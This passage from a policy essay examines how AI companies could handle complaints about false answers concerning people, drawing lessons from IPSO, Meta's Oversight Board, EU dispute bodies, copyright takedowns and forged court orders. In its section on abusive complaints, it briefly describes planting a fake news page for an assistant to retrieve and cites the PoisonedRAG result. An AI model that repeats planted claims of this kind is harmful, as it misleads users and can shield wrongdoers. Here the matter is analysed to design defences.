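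Publishers fund IPSO through a company they control, and working editors have a strong say in the Code. In IPSO's *10 years of regulated journalism*, its chief executive welcomed a new funding settlement that publishers agreed in 2024. In *Professor Arday, IPSO, and the press*, Wragg argues that publishers' power to leave IPSO matters more than their funding of it. He argues that some would leave if IPSO punished them, as the publisher Northern & Shell left the Press Complaints Commission. Wragg is a professor of media law, but he was writing for Hacked Off, which campaigns for stricter press regulation, and he is inferring IPSO's motives from its record.

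The record is at least consistent with his view. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) confirms that IPSO has never issued a fine or launched a standards investigation, its procedure for serious or systematic breaches. IPSO also has no power to make a newspaper apologise. It had an obvious opportunity to launch a standards investigation in September 2024, when the Jewish Chronicle withdrew several articles by a freelance journalist about the war in Gaza after reports that they were fabricated. According to Press Gazette, IPSO received repeated calls for an investigation but instead met the newspaper's managers three times. It concluded that the Chronicle had acted decisively by removing the articles and apologising. That may well have been the right result for the Chronicle, but it remains unclear how serious a breach must be for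 IPSO to launch a standards investigation.

Britain's culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, also has doubts about IPSO. Shipton, in *Pushback as Culture Secretary criticises press regulator*, quotes her asking whether it upholds only 1% of complaints because everything newspapers print is true or because the system "needs to be more robust". Tobitt (2026), in *Lisa Nandy 'really concerned' by lack of complaints upheld by IPSO*, reports that she also promised to act cautiously on press regulation.

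The 1% figure is correct but not very informative. The Spectator attracted 469 complaints in 2025 about seven articles, so one ruling can settle hundreds of complaints, and a public campaign can lower the percentage without any change at IPSO. The committee upheld 46% of the 115 cases it decided.

IPSO emphasises that 68% of investigations had a "favourable outcome for complainants". This counts 193 settlements and 53 upheld complaints, or 246 out of 364 once duplicates are excluded. A settlement shows only that the complainant accepted an offer, though Press Gazette describes these complainants as satisfied. The Press Recognition Panel says that upheld complaints and settlements together make up less than 4% of everything IPSO recorded. Neither percentage shows how often people succeed when they complain about an article on themselves, which is what an affected party would want to know.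 Sparkes and Chivers add that IPSO dismissed 3,785 complaints at the first stage in 2025 without publishing its reasons.

Complainants also object to small corrections. In *Climate misinformation and press regulation*, Goodall describes complaining about fifteen errors in a Daily Mail article on wind power. Almost a year later, IPSO ordered the newspaper to amend one sentence. This is his own account, published on Hacked Off's site, and some of the fifteen may have been matters of opinion. Even if his other fourteen complaints were unfounded, almost a year is a long time to wait for a one-sentence correction.

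The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Independent and the Evening Standard have stayed outside IPSO and handle complaints themselves. The Guardian's readers' editor may be more independent than many outside regulators, but a reader whose complaint is rejected there cannot take it to IPSO.

IPSO's main answer to its critics is an outside review by Sir Bill Jeffrey, a former head of the Ministry of Defence's civil service, whom it appointed in 2022. According to IPSO, he found it "well-led and managed" and "operating independently", and made 29 recommendations. The Press Recognition Panel came to almost the opposite conclusion in May 2026, calling IPSO "a de facto trade body". IPSO chose its own reviewer, while the Panel exists to promote a system that IPSO has declined to join. Both can still be partly right, because Jeffrey's finding is compatible with a committee that decides each case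 fairly, and the Panel's main complaint is about the cases IPSO never takes up and the powers it never uses.

### What AI companies could adopt

A public code would improve on most AI companies' complaint forms. Complainants would know what they had to show, and outsiders could tell whether the company had followed its own rules. Clause 1's two duties would suit AI answers well, because a company might not be to blame for the first false answer about someone but could still breach the code by failing to correct it after a complaint. People outside the AI companies should have a large say in drafting the code, since a company working alone would be tempted to define "significant" inaccuracy very narrowly.

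Publishing the reasons for decisions would help too. IPSO's rulings show how it treats a misleading headline or a missing denial, and a similar collection for AI answers would gradually settle questions such as whether "kingpin" is a fair description of James Keene. The rulings would need to leave out the names of private individuals, because a search-based answer could otherwise find the ruling and repeat the accusation. IPSO already lets complainants ask for anonymity, but its committee usually prefers to publish in full. Rulings on complaints about AI answers should be anonymous by default.

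IPSO resolves more cases through mediation than through rulings. In mediation, an AI company could offer, for example, to block the claim, carry a reply or message the users who read the claim. But a company could settle every strong complaint and so never have a ruling against it. IPSO publishes a record of the complaints it mediates during an investigation, and a similar record for AI companies would at least let outsiders notice if the same fault recurred.

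An AI company couldn't wait 28 days for the two sides to talk, though. MacIsaac had a concert within days, and an average IPSO case would have ended long after it. A newspaper would reasonably resist taking down an article during an investigation, because the whole article would vanish. An AI company can withhold one accusation for a few weeks without changing its other answers about the person.

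The power to order where a correction appears needs more adaptation. An AI assistant has no homepage that its users read for news, so an order to keep a correction in the top half of the homepage for 24 hours would achieve little. The equivalent is an order to put the correction in the chats where the false claim appeared. A reviewer could specify the wording, which chats should receive it and how soon.

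Ruling on a single text does not work for AI systems. IPSO's committee rules on one article and can check the next day whether the newspaper has printed the correction. An AI system rewords its answers, so the reviewer would have to rule on the claim itself, for example that Keene is serving a life sentence, in every product and however the system phrases it. Checking compliance would then take the same repeated testing as any other fix.

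Even ruling on each claim can miss a pattern. Wragg cites a count of 249 newspaper articles about the academic Jason Arday in 22 days. After Arday's death in 2026, *More than 50 MPs and peers call for press regulator to investigate* (Barber, 2026) reported that the politicians wanted IPSO to judge whether the coverage was proportionate. IPSO could not judge that by checking the accuracy of individual articles. In October the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP launches Call for Information* (2026) asked how regulators should deal with such cumulative harm, noting that news now also reaches people through AI tools. An AI system that falsely accuses someone of a different crime each month presents the same problem, and a regulator that waits for individual complaints would be slow to see it.

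Voluntary membership would be riskier for a regulator of AI companies than for a press regulator. IPSO has enough members to survive losing one, but a regulator funded by half a dozen AI companies could lose a large part of its budget if the biggest left after an unfavourable ruling. A small fee like Sweden's would be unlikely to deter companies of this size. The newspaper model relies heavily on newsrooms being embarrassed to publish rulings against themselves, and it is uncertain whether an AI company would feel the same about a correction that only a few dozen users see.

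## Appeal boards for online platforms

Social media companies handle disputes on a far larger scale than any press regulator. By February 2026, users in the EU had contested about 165 million decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account, through the companies' own procedures. The companies reversed about 30% of them, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

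A complaint asks a company to decide what to do about a problem, and an appeal asks someone who did not make that decision to review it. Suppose an AI assistant tells users that a teacher stole from his school, and an employee of the AI company rejects his complaint because she found an article about a theft there. Writing to her again would only repeat the complaint, but asking an outside reviewer whether the article is about him would be an appeal. People often confuse the two, and *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, has a category for "appeals" that are really new reports. An appeal also needs a decision to review. OpenAI sets no deadline for deciding removal requests, so someone who never gets an answer has nothing to appeal.

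### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now called Meta, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, when critics were attacking the company both for leaving up hate speech and for removing legitimate posts. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020 and now has 21 members. Users can ask it to review Meta's decision to remove a post or leave it up. Under its charter, the Board's powers include requesting information from Meta, interpreting the company's content rules and instructing it to allow or remove content (Oversight Board, 2023).

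Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust, starting with $130 million and adding $150 million in 2022, according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). The Board's five-year report, *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* (December 2025), explains that Meta cannot withdraw money already committed because it dislikes a ruling. But Meta can reduce or end future funding. Social Media Today reports that Meta considered pulling the funding before agreeing in May 2026 to support the Board through 2028. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* gives a Reuters figure of $13 million for the new funding, compared with Meta's 2024 commitment of at least $30 million a year for three years.

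The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). It chooses cases partly by its own priorities, such as automated moderation, so an ordinary user has almost no chance of a ruling. The Board reserves expedited decisions for urgent situations and issues them within 30 days of accepting a case, but it made only two in 2024. If the Board spends $30 million a year, each decision costs about $460,000, although the money also pays for research and policy work. The annual report describes the 2024 payment as $30 million in total, so the real cost may be lower, but it would still be far too high for a dispute about one plumber.

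Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board can also recommend broader changes, which Meta may refuse as long as it replies publicly within 60 days. The five-year report's claim that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations is generous. Of the 317 recommendations in the annual report's breakdown, published information shows that Meta fully implemented 60 and partly implemented 47, together about a third of the total. Meta had reported progress on another 89, and it claimed without publishing evidence that it had already done, or was already doing, the work on 47 more.

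Even so, the Board's recommendations probably help more people than its rulings, which cover 65 posts a year. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word *shaheed*, loosely "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. The word led to more removals than any other. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice on it, the number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%.

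### The Board's interest in AI

The Board has begun to work on generative AI, but as an adviser. Its five-year report promised more attention to the design of chatbots and AI agents, and its co-chair repeated the promise in *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026). Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* quotes Carozza describing "really preliminary" conversations with companies other than Meta. By April 2026, however, Meta had declined to move forward with the Board's plan to work with other companies, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. The Board then invited comments for a paper on chatbots for teenagers (Oversight Board, *Public Comments Portal*, 2026).

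These appeal boards give people misrepresented by an AI answer nowhere to appeal. Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's claims about him, and Meta's Oversight Board probably could not have helped him. The Board can order Meta to allow or remove content, but its charter limits it to the powers listed there. An order about what a chatbot may say in future would probably require a new charter.

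Some people want AI companies to set up similar bodies. Board member Nossel argues in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* for outside oversight of the document that Anthropic wrote to guide its model Claude. The Living Library carries a proposal for AI companies to build internal courts, whose rulings would gradually clarify the rules their models follow. Such a court could help by deciding, for example, when an answer may mention an unproven accusation. But the company would still be judging itself, which people most want to avoid once it has rejected their complaint.

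### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

EU law gives users two ways to appeal without going to court. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users challenge their decisions through an internal procedure, and platforms can't leave the outcome to software alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an out-of-court body, either after the internal appeal or instead of it. National regulators certify these bodies for independence and expertise, and the certification is valid throughout the EU.

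Suppose a video on TikTok falsely accuses a café owner in Lyon of poisoning a customer. She reports it, but TikTok leaves it up. She can appeal to TikTok and, if that fails, choose a dispute body, because the EU's Digital Services Act also covers people whose reports a platform has rejected. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 if the case is complex. *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, from the Czech telecoms regulator CTU, explains that she pays nothing or a nominal fee and can still go to court. TikTok has to take part in good faith, but it doesn't have to accept the decision.

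Platforms pay the dispute bodies' fees even in cases they win, but the fees can't exceed the cost of handling the case. Users choose the body, so one with a reputation for siding with users could attract more cases and more fees. The limit on fees weakens this incentive, which is roughly the opposite of the one industry funding gives IPSO.

The procedure is also hard to use. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, found that platforms sometimes give no reference number or have no internal complaint procedure. People then struggle to follow up on a decision or preserve evidence.

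### Decisions made without the evidence

Appeals Centre Europe, which covers six social media platforms, started with a grant from the Oversight Board's trust, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) states that it received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. The Centre made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. In 7,378 of them, or 72%, the platform had not sent the disputed content, so the Centre found for the user by default. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

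According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), more than three-quarters of the Centre's first 1,500 decisions overturned the platform's decision. Courthouse News noted that users won only about half the time when the platform handed over the material. Reports on the Centre often also count defaults, where the platform did not hand over the material, as wins for users, which would raise that figure to 88%.

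*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded, and in 72.1% of those it reviewed in substance. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, 66% of decisions rested on missing information. Some of the article's writers work for User Rights, so its claims about the value of the system deserve some caution, though these figures are unflattering.

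Most of the Centre's default decisions concern suspended accounts. It received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspensions from Facebook and Instagram, and Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 cases. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the content. Ruling against a company that sends nothing is fair, since otherwise it could win by staying silent. But a user who wins by default often gets nothing from it, because the ruling doesn't bind the platform and nobody has checked whether the suspension was justified.

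TikTok follows User Rights' recommendations far more often than Meta. User Rights calculates that the outcome matched its recommendation in 64.9% of cases overall, nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases where it agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on posts that three civil society groups had reported, and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

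Platforms sometimes reverse their decisions before an appeal board rules. At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended because the platform corrected its decision after seeing the user's explanation. In 31 of the Oversight Board's 65 decisions in 2024, Meta reversed its decision after the Board picked the case. For many people, an appeal may be most useful because it makes someone at the company read the complaint properly.

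### What an overturn rate measures

A platform can have 59% of its appealed decisions overturned even if only 2% of all its decisions are wrong. Suppose it makes a million decisions and gets 20,000 wrong. If one in ten of the people it wronged appeals, there are 2,000 justified appeals. If one in 700 of the 980,000 people it treated correctly also appeals, there are 1,400 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would overturn 2,000 of the 3,400 appealed decisions, or about 59%.

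A much worse platform could have the same overturn rate. If it got 200,000 decisions wrong but only one in a hundred of the people affected appealed, there would again be 2,000 justified appeals. With 1,400 unjustified ones, the reviewer would still overturn 59% of the appealed decisions. The rate depends heavily on who appeals, and platforms that hide their appeal procedures may deter people with good cases as well as bad ones.

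The Appeals Centre's figures vary with who brings the case and what it is about. When it reviewed posts reported by digiQ, a Slovak online safety group, it disagreed with the platform 84% of the time, compared with 64% for posts reported by the Polish group Never Again. It disagreed with platforms in 70% of cases about hate speech they had left up, but in only 37% of those about harassment and 31% of those about misinformation, the categories closest to a false claim about a person. Platforms may handle harassment better, or people who feel hurt by a post may report it even when it breaks no rule. An overturn rate can't distinguish between these explanations. The Oversight Board's rulings are even weaker evidence of Meta's overall accuracy, because the Board picks its cases.

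An AI company could estimate how often it mishandles complaints by asking an outside reviewer to reconsider a random sample of all its complaint decisions, including those that nobody appealed. If it had rejected 5,000 complaints and the reviewer found 30 mistakes in a random 300, the error rate would be about 10%, and probably between 7% and 14%. This would not measure how often its AI system makes false claims.

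### Whether the Act covers AI answers

The Digital Services Act's right of appeal probably doesn't cover most AI answers. *Article 21 Out of Court Dispute Settlement Guidance and Application Form* (2024), published by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes Article 21 as covering "content moderation decisions of online platforms". The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public, and content moderation as dealing with information that users provide. When ChatGPT invents an accusation, no user has provided it, and the answer usually goes to one person. An AI Overview reaches more people, but Google's software writes it, and Articles 20 and 21 don't apply to search engines, which the Act puts in a separate category.

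The best argument for including AI answers is the Act's purpose. A company that refuses to correct a false answer has as much power over someone's reputation as one that refuses to remove a false post, and the person or organisation affected has the same need for an independent decision. This is a good reason to extend the Act, but a court would have to stretch its present wording a long way to cover AI answers. The Munich ruling makes this harder, because if an AI Overview is Google's own content, no user provided it.

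The Act covers some AI-generated text. If someone posts a screenshot of a false AI answer on Facebook, the affected party can report it like any other post. Grok's false statement about Campact appeared on X, which is an online platform, but X could argue that its own chatbot is not a user. Companies dispute the Act's limits even in simpler cases. YouTube, for example, still maintains that the Act doesn't cover comments. User Rights considered about half of its inadmissible cases to be outside Article 21. A person misrepresented by an AI answer might therefore wait months to learn that the dispute body can't help.

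Without any change in the law, an AI company such as OpenAI could agree by contract to send disputed complaints to an outside body and follow its rulings. This would give affected parties more redress than the Act gives social media users.

### Few long rulings or many short ones

Nobody knows how many people would appeal against an AI company's decisions. If 10,000 did so each year, existing bodies would take very different lengths of time to deal with their appeals.

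| Body | Cases decided in a year, excluding defaults | Time needed for 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | 65 | 154 years |
| IPSO's Complaints Committee | 115 | 87 years |
| Appeals Centre Europe | 2,907 | About 3½ years |

These rates partly reflect each body's budget. A better guide to the work involved is *Service Fees*, in which the Italian dispute body ADR Center estimates that a routine case about one post takes no more than two hours of professional work. At that rate, 10,000 appeals would take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for about 13 full-time reviewers at 1,600 hours each. An appeal about an AI answer would often take longer, because the reviewer has to look at the company's logs, the linked sources and perhaps a batch of new answers. At six hours each, the company would need to pay for about 38 reviewers, which any of the large AI companies could afford.

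Short rulings suit most of these disputes. The teacher wants to know whether the reviewer agrees that the article is about another man, and the reviewer can explain that in three sentences. A long analysis of freedom of expression would only delay the answer. But quick decisions can be careless, as American credit report disputes have shown, so the reviewer should have to state which source they read and why it does or doesn't support the claim.

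Long rulings are better for changing how a system works. A reviewer who had seen the mix-up between Ashley MacIsaac and another man could recommend that Google's software match an age or profession before attributing a conviction to anyone. That might protect thousands of people who will never complain, whereas a short ruling protects only MacIsaac. But someone has to choose which cases get a long ruling, and almost everyone whose case the Oversight Board doesn't choose gets nothing.

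An AI appeal body could rule briefly on every eligible appeal and write a full opinion when the same fault keeps appearing. Large numbers of small cases can reveal patterns that a single case would not. Most of digiQ's disputes involved hate speech in Slovak that platforms' filters had missed or that nobody had assessed. Appeals Centre Europe passed this on to the European Commission, which had asked for evidence about systemic risks. At 10,000 appeals a year, full opinions on one in 200 would mean 50 a year, close to the Oversight Board's output.

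The short rulings should bind the company, because it can easily withhold one false claim and the affected party gains nothing from advice the company ignores. For recommendations about the system's design, it is enough to require the company to reply publicly within a fixed time, as Meta must to the Oversight Board, and to give evidence of any change it says it has made. Reviewers may misjudge what engineers can do, and a rule that prevents one kind of error can cause another, such as omitting a real conviction because no source gives an age.

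## False and abusive complaints

A builder with a fraud conviction can use the same complaint form as a teacher whom an AI assistant has wrongly called a thief. If the AI company believes the builder, its assistant stops mentioning the conviction and he wins customers. Any reputation firm he hired earns its fee, and the AI company avoids a dispute. The customers who would have gone elsewhere lose out, and they can't object because nothing in the assistant's answer shows that a conviction was left out.

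A complaint is abusive if the complainant knows that the disputed statement is true, or doesn't care whether it is. Many unfounded complaints are honest mistakes. Most of the evidence on unfounded complaints comes from older systems for removing material from the internet, and researchers often can't tell abuse from error because they see the complaint but not the motive.

### Copyright notices

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shields companies that host or link to other people's material from liability for copyright infringement by those people, if the companies promptly remove what a copyright owner reports. Whoever posted the material can send a counter-notice to get it restored.

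*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them about Google's web search. The requests covered six months and came from Lumen, a public archive of such notices. Berkeley law students helped check the sample by hand, and nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. In about one in 25, the material did not match the work the sender wanted to protect, which would mean some 4.5 million such requests in the full set. Many of these problems came from carelessness. All the requests in the sample appeared to come from automated software, some of which kept reporting websites that had already closed.

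A separate sample of requests about Google's image search, where people mostly wrote their own notices, was worse, with 70% raising serious questions. One person had sent 53% of the requests in the sample, all of them probably invalid. About 36% of the other requests were in doubt. Neither sample contained any sign of a counter-notice, and the companies the researchers interviewed called the procedure impractical.

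Google helped pay for the study and benefits from a finding that many notices are bad, although it had no say in the methods or results. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that most of the sampled notices went to Google, so the 30% figure doesn't describe all copyright notices. This is a fair point, since most of the companies interviewed for the study still received few notices and had staff read them. Complaints about AI answers will probably be more like the image-search notices, because individuals will write many of them, and one determined person could send a large share.

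People also use copyright notices to try to remove criticism. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*, Eugene Volokh describes a notice whose sender claimed to own an article Volokh had written. Google left the article in its search results.

### Forged court orders

Volokh's *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021) describes how people trick Google into hiding web pages. If a court has found a page libellous, Google often removes it from search results even when the order binds only the page's author. In 2016 it removed a business journal's report after receiving a fake Miami judgment against the reporter. Nobody had sued her, and the case number belonged to an unrelated lawsuit.

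Volokh found more than 90 apparent forgeries like this one. He also found about 30 cases in which the defendant seems not to have existed. In these, the claimant or a reputation firm sends the court a complaint and an admission signed in the invented defendant's name, and the judge, seeing no dispute, grants the order. In about 30 others, a real person apparently confessed to writing a post that someone else had written. In about 60, the claimant seems to have made no real effort to find the defendant, who therefore never appeared in court to contest the claim.

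There are more than 200 suspect court orders in total, mostly from between 2012 and October 2016. Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* describes them as close to 200 out of 700. Volokh's own summary suggests that the 700 were only the seemingly legitimate orders, which would lower the suspect share from about 29% to about 22%. Either figure is alarming because most people would accept a court order without question. Google seems to catch most of the plain forgeries by checking court records, but it can't easily tell when a defendant in a real lawsuit is imaginary.

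People can make money from false complaints. The Volokh Conspiracy's *CBS News Story on Forged Court Orders* quotes a reporter asking how links from a $7,500 removal contract ended up in a fake court order bearing the client's name.

### The right to be forgotten

In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a complaint by a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, that a Google search for his name still led to newspaper notices from 1998 about a forced sale of property over his debts. The notices were accurate. The court held that people can ask a search engine to remove results for their name that are inadequate, irrelevant, no longer relevant or excessive, unless the public interest outweighs their privacy. The pages stay online, and other searches can still find them.

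People can lawfully hide true information by asking Google to delist it under European privacy law, so they have no need to lie. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* reports 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses by 16 February 2025. Google had delisted 51.3% of the addresses it had reviewed. *Polacy chcą usuwać swoje dane z Google. Tylu wniosków jeszcze nie było* (Tokarz, 2026) reports nearly 250,000 European requests, apparently since the start of 2026. Google's data show about 177,000 for all of 2024, so demand seems to be growing quickly.

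The refusal rate does not measure abuse, because Google also refuses duplicates and requests with technical problems, and many refused applicants misjudged how much the public interest counts. Some of Google's examples do show who would gain from hiding information. A Bulgarian politician asked it to hide eleven articles and posts about his allegedly illegal professional practice, and Google refused to hide any of them. A social worker asked it to hide five news reports about a man who had gone to prison for raping a family member and abusing two other minors. Google refused to hide four and asked for more information about the fifth.

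*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019), an analysis by Google employees of the first five years of requests, found that 1,000 applicants, 0.2% of the total, had asked for the removal of 16% of the addresses. Many of these applicants were law firms and reputation services. This concentration doesn't necessarily indicate abuse, because a lawyer who files for 300 clients counts as one applicant. Since 2016, private individuals have made about 91% of requests, and politicians and officials less than 2%. The figures also leave out the crudest abuse, automated spam requests, which Google stopped counting in 2017, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*.

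### Reviews, lawsuits and the police

German businesses can easily challenge bad reviews. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a hotel generally only has to tell a review site that the reviewer was never a guest. The site then has to investigate, usually by asking the reviewer for some proof of the stay. A guest who threw away the receipt or ignores the email is likely to lose the review. The rule protects hotels from competitors who pose as guests, but a business can also make the same claim about every critical review, and law firms and agencies sell this service at a fixed price per review. Since 2025 Google Maps has shown on German listings roughly how many reviews it removed after defamation complaints, but not how many of those reviews were genuine. An AI assistant that summarises a restaurant's reviews can use only those that remain.

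Some claimants go to court mainly to wear a critic down with legal costs. These cases are known as SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia faced more than 40 libel cases when a car bomb killed her in 2017. An EU directive of 2024, often called Daphne's law, lets judges dismiss manifestly unfounded cases early and make the claimant pay the critic's costs. Member states had until 7 May 2026 to put it into national law, and Malta did so in 2024. The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so a critic sued by a local developer has these protections only if national law extends them to domestic cases. It also doesn't cover complaint forms, which are free to submit and don't go before a judge.

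Public authorities also make complaints. *Content removal requests from Indian agencies, courts to Google jump 61 pc* (IANS, 2026) reports that Indian courts and agencies sent Google 4,006 removal requests in the first half of 2026. Defamation was a ground in 2,130 of them. Courts sent only 695 requests of any kind, so the police or other agencies must have sent at least 1,435 of the defamation requests. Some were surely sent on behalf of people who had been libelled, but officials can also use such requests against their own critics. An AI company that automatically obeyed police requests would make it easy for officials to suppress true accusations.

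### What AI adds

Anyone can now use AI to produce a long, confident legal complaint in a minute. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* counts 16,160 new cases, 45% more than in 2024, and notes that many complainants had used AI, which added to the volume and complexity of the paperwork. The count includes requests for advice, and only 3,385 cases went on to complaint handling, a rise of 27%. The Commission warns that AI-drafted complaints often lead to "inaccurate or invalid requests", which can delay the complainant's own case. It does not call these complaints abusive, and most of them probably came from people who couldn't afford a lawyer. But a reputation firm can use the same tools to send 500 differently worded complaints, and reviewers could no longer spot them by looking for identical text.

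A complainant can also provoke a false answer. He might ask leading questions a hundred times, save the one answer that calls him a murderer, and demand money or a block on his name. Google accused Robby Starbuck of something similar. As with a faked screenshot, this does little harm if the complainant only wants the false claim corrected, but a block on his name would also hide any real convictions.

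Someone can plant a false page for an assistant to find. Volokh suspects that some reputation firms posted libellous comments under newspaper articles to have an excuse for getting the whole article out of Google's results. More simply, our builder could set up a site that looks like a local newspaper, publish a story that an appeal court has cleared him, and cite it in his complaint. The assistant might repeat the story, and a hurried reviewer might accept it as evidence. PoisonedRAG, a 2024 experiment, added five false texts per question to a collection of millions, and the AI system gave the answer those texts were written to produce about 90% of the time. This would be harder on the open web, where the planted page first has to rank well in a search, but few pages compete for the name of a small building firm.

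The company can avoid all this work by training its assistant not to mention accusations against anyone. ChatGPT's name blocks were a crude version of this, but they produced a visible error. If an assistant replies that it has no information about a struck-off doctor, users see no sign that anything was withheld. The omission would also be missing from complaint statistics, because nobody would have complained about that doctor. Outsiders could detect such omissions by asking the assistant about a few hundred people whose convictions are on public record and checking whether the share of answers that mention the convictions falls over time.

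### An example with numbers

Suppose an AI company receives 10,000 complaints in a year, of which 8,000 are honest and correct and 2,000 are abusive. The split is invented because nobody knows the real one. If the company grants every complaint, it suppresses 2,000 true statements and will probably receive more abusive complaints the next year, because people will learn that complaints always succeed.

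If reviewers accept 90% of the honest complaints and 10% of the abusive ones, the company suppresses only 200 true statements, but 800 honest complainants get no remedy. If half of the rejected complainants appeal to new reviewers who are just as accurate, another 360 honest complainants and 90 abusive ones succeed. That leaves 440 honest complainants without a remedy and 290 true statements suppressed.

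Whether the appeal was worth it depends on what the statements are about. A warning about a surgeon who operated drunk might protect dozens of patients, while a wrongly rejected complaint might make one person lose a job. I expect most people would accept 90 extra suppressions to help 360 people if the statements were about unpaid bills, but would hesitate if they were about violence.

Making a complaint form harder to use can give worse results than relying on review alone. Suppose a company has 8,000 honest complainants and 2,000 abusive ones, and demanding a passport scan deters 5% of the honest ones and 20% of the abusive ones, which is 400 people in each group. Without the demand, 360 of those honest complainants and 40 of those abusive ones would have succeeded. The demand therefore protects 40 true statements and saves some reviewing time, but it stops 360 people with a good case from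 getting redress. Obstacles add less as review improves, because fewer abusive complaints get through it.

### What the defences cost honest complainants

Proof of identity stops a rival from complaining in a builder's name, but it doesn't stop the builder from making a false complaint himself. Google's delisting form asks for a document but doesn't require government identification, which seems a sensible compromise. A woman who has changed her address to escape a violent partner has good reason not to send her passport to a company whose assistant is already giving out false information about her.

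A signed statement is easy to provide. American copyright law requires senders of takedown notices to declare under penalty of perjury only that they may act for the owner, and Urban and colleagues recommend extending this to the substance of the claim. The threat of prosecution could frighten honest people who are unsure of a legal term, such as a shopkeeper who doesn't know whether a debt arrangement counts as insolvency. A declaration that the complaint is true to the best of the complainant's knowledge would avoid this problem, but it would not deter people who are willing to forge a judge's signature.

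Requiring evidence of falsity is the most effective defence against false complaints, provided that somebody checks the evidence. Volokh advises looking up every court order in the court's own records and, where possible, asking the author of the disputed text. But courts sometimes seal or destroy the file when they clear an old conviction, so the person with the strongest claim to be left alone may hold an order that nobody can confirm. Volokh suggests that courts offer a way to verify such orders.

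Complainants also need to be able to send evidence, such as an acquittal, because reviewers are unlikely to decide correctly without it. In October 2026 a Milan court ruled that Google's handling of delisting requests fell short of the GDPR, partly because it relied on standardised, automated replies, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google* (2026) reports that the court gave Google until 15 November to accept documents and give understandable reasons for refusals. Google disagrees and plans to appeal, according to Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026).

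If the company tells the source about a complaint, the source can defend a true statement. A newspaper could reply within a day that the builder's appeal failed. But it could also run a new story about his attempt to hide the old one. That would be fair to him, but it would harm again someone whom the newspaper had confused with a criminal. Sweden's regulator fined Google in 2020 partly for telling websites which pages it had delisted, since they could then republish them at a new address. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024) reports that Google now tells publishers only that it has removed something. An AI company could ask the publisher a factual question about the article, such as the convicted man's age, without mentioning the complaint. It could not do this for a claim the AI invented, because there would be no publisher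 to ask.

Volokh would have missed most of the suspect lawsuits without Lumen's public log, which gave him the case numbers he needed to find the court files. A log of AI complaints would help in the same way, but like published rulings it would have to leave out the victims' names. Forgeries are much harder to trace without the names, so vetted researchers would need access to the complete version. Somebody would also have to maintain the log. In *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, Van der Sar found in late 2026 that Google's public copyright page had not changed since May and that the current data were available only as a 16-gigabyte download.

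People who file abusive complaints are rarely penalised. US prosecutors charged one forger, who pleaded guilty, and The Volokh Conspiracy recounts that someone later tried to get Google to hide the blog's post about such prosecutions. The Texas attorney general sued a company over an alleged business in falsified orders, according to Lumen. Both cases concern outright forgery, and few prosecutors would pursue a false statement on a web form. An AI company can suspend people who complain too often, as Google does, but that would also penalise people whose AI-drafted complaints were wrong but made in good faith. It would be fairer to suspend agents who repeatedly submit forged documents, and to let their clients complain for themselves.

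A fee is the worst of these defences. Twenty dollars would not deter a firm with a $7,500 contract, but it would put off a cleaner who has just lost a job over a false answer, even with the promise of a refund if she won. A charge for agents who file more than, say, a hundred complaints a year would fall mostly on businesses that can afford it, although advice charities would need an exemption.

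## What a fair complaints process would contain

*What Comes After Harm?* (2025) observes that when an AI system harms someone, the only public response is often a denial or apology from the company. Anyone who wants AI companies to do more has to explain why the companies owe more. The usual answer is a duty after notice, which requires a company to stop making a false claim once someone has pointed it out.

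### The argument for a duty after notice

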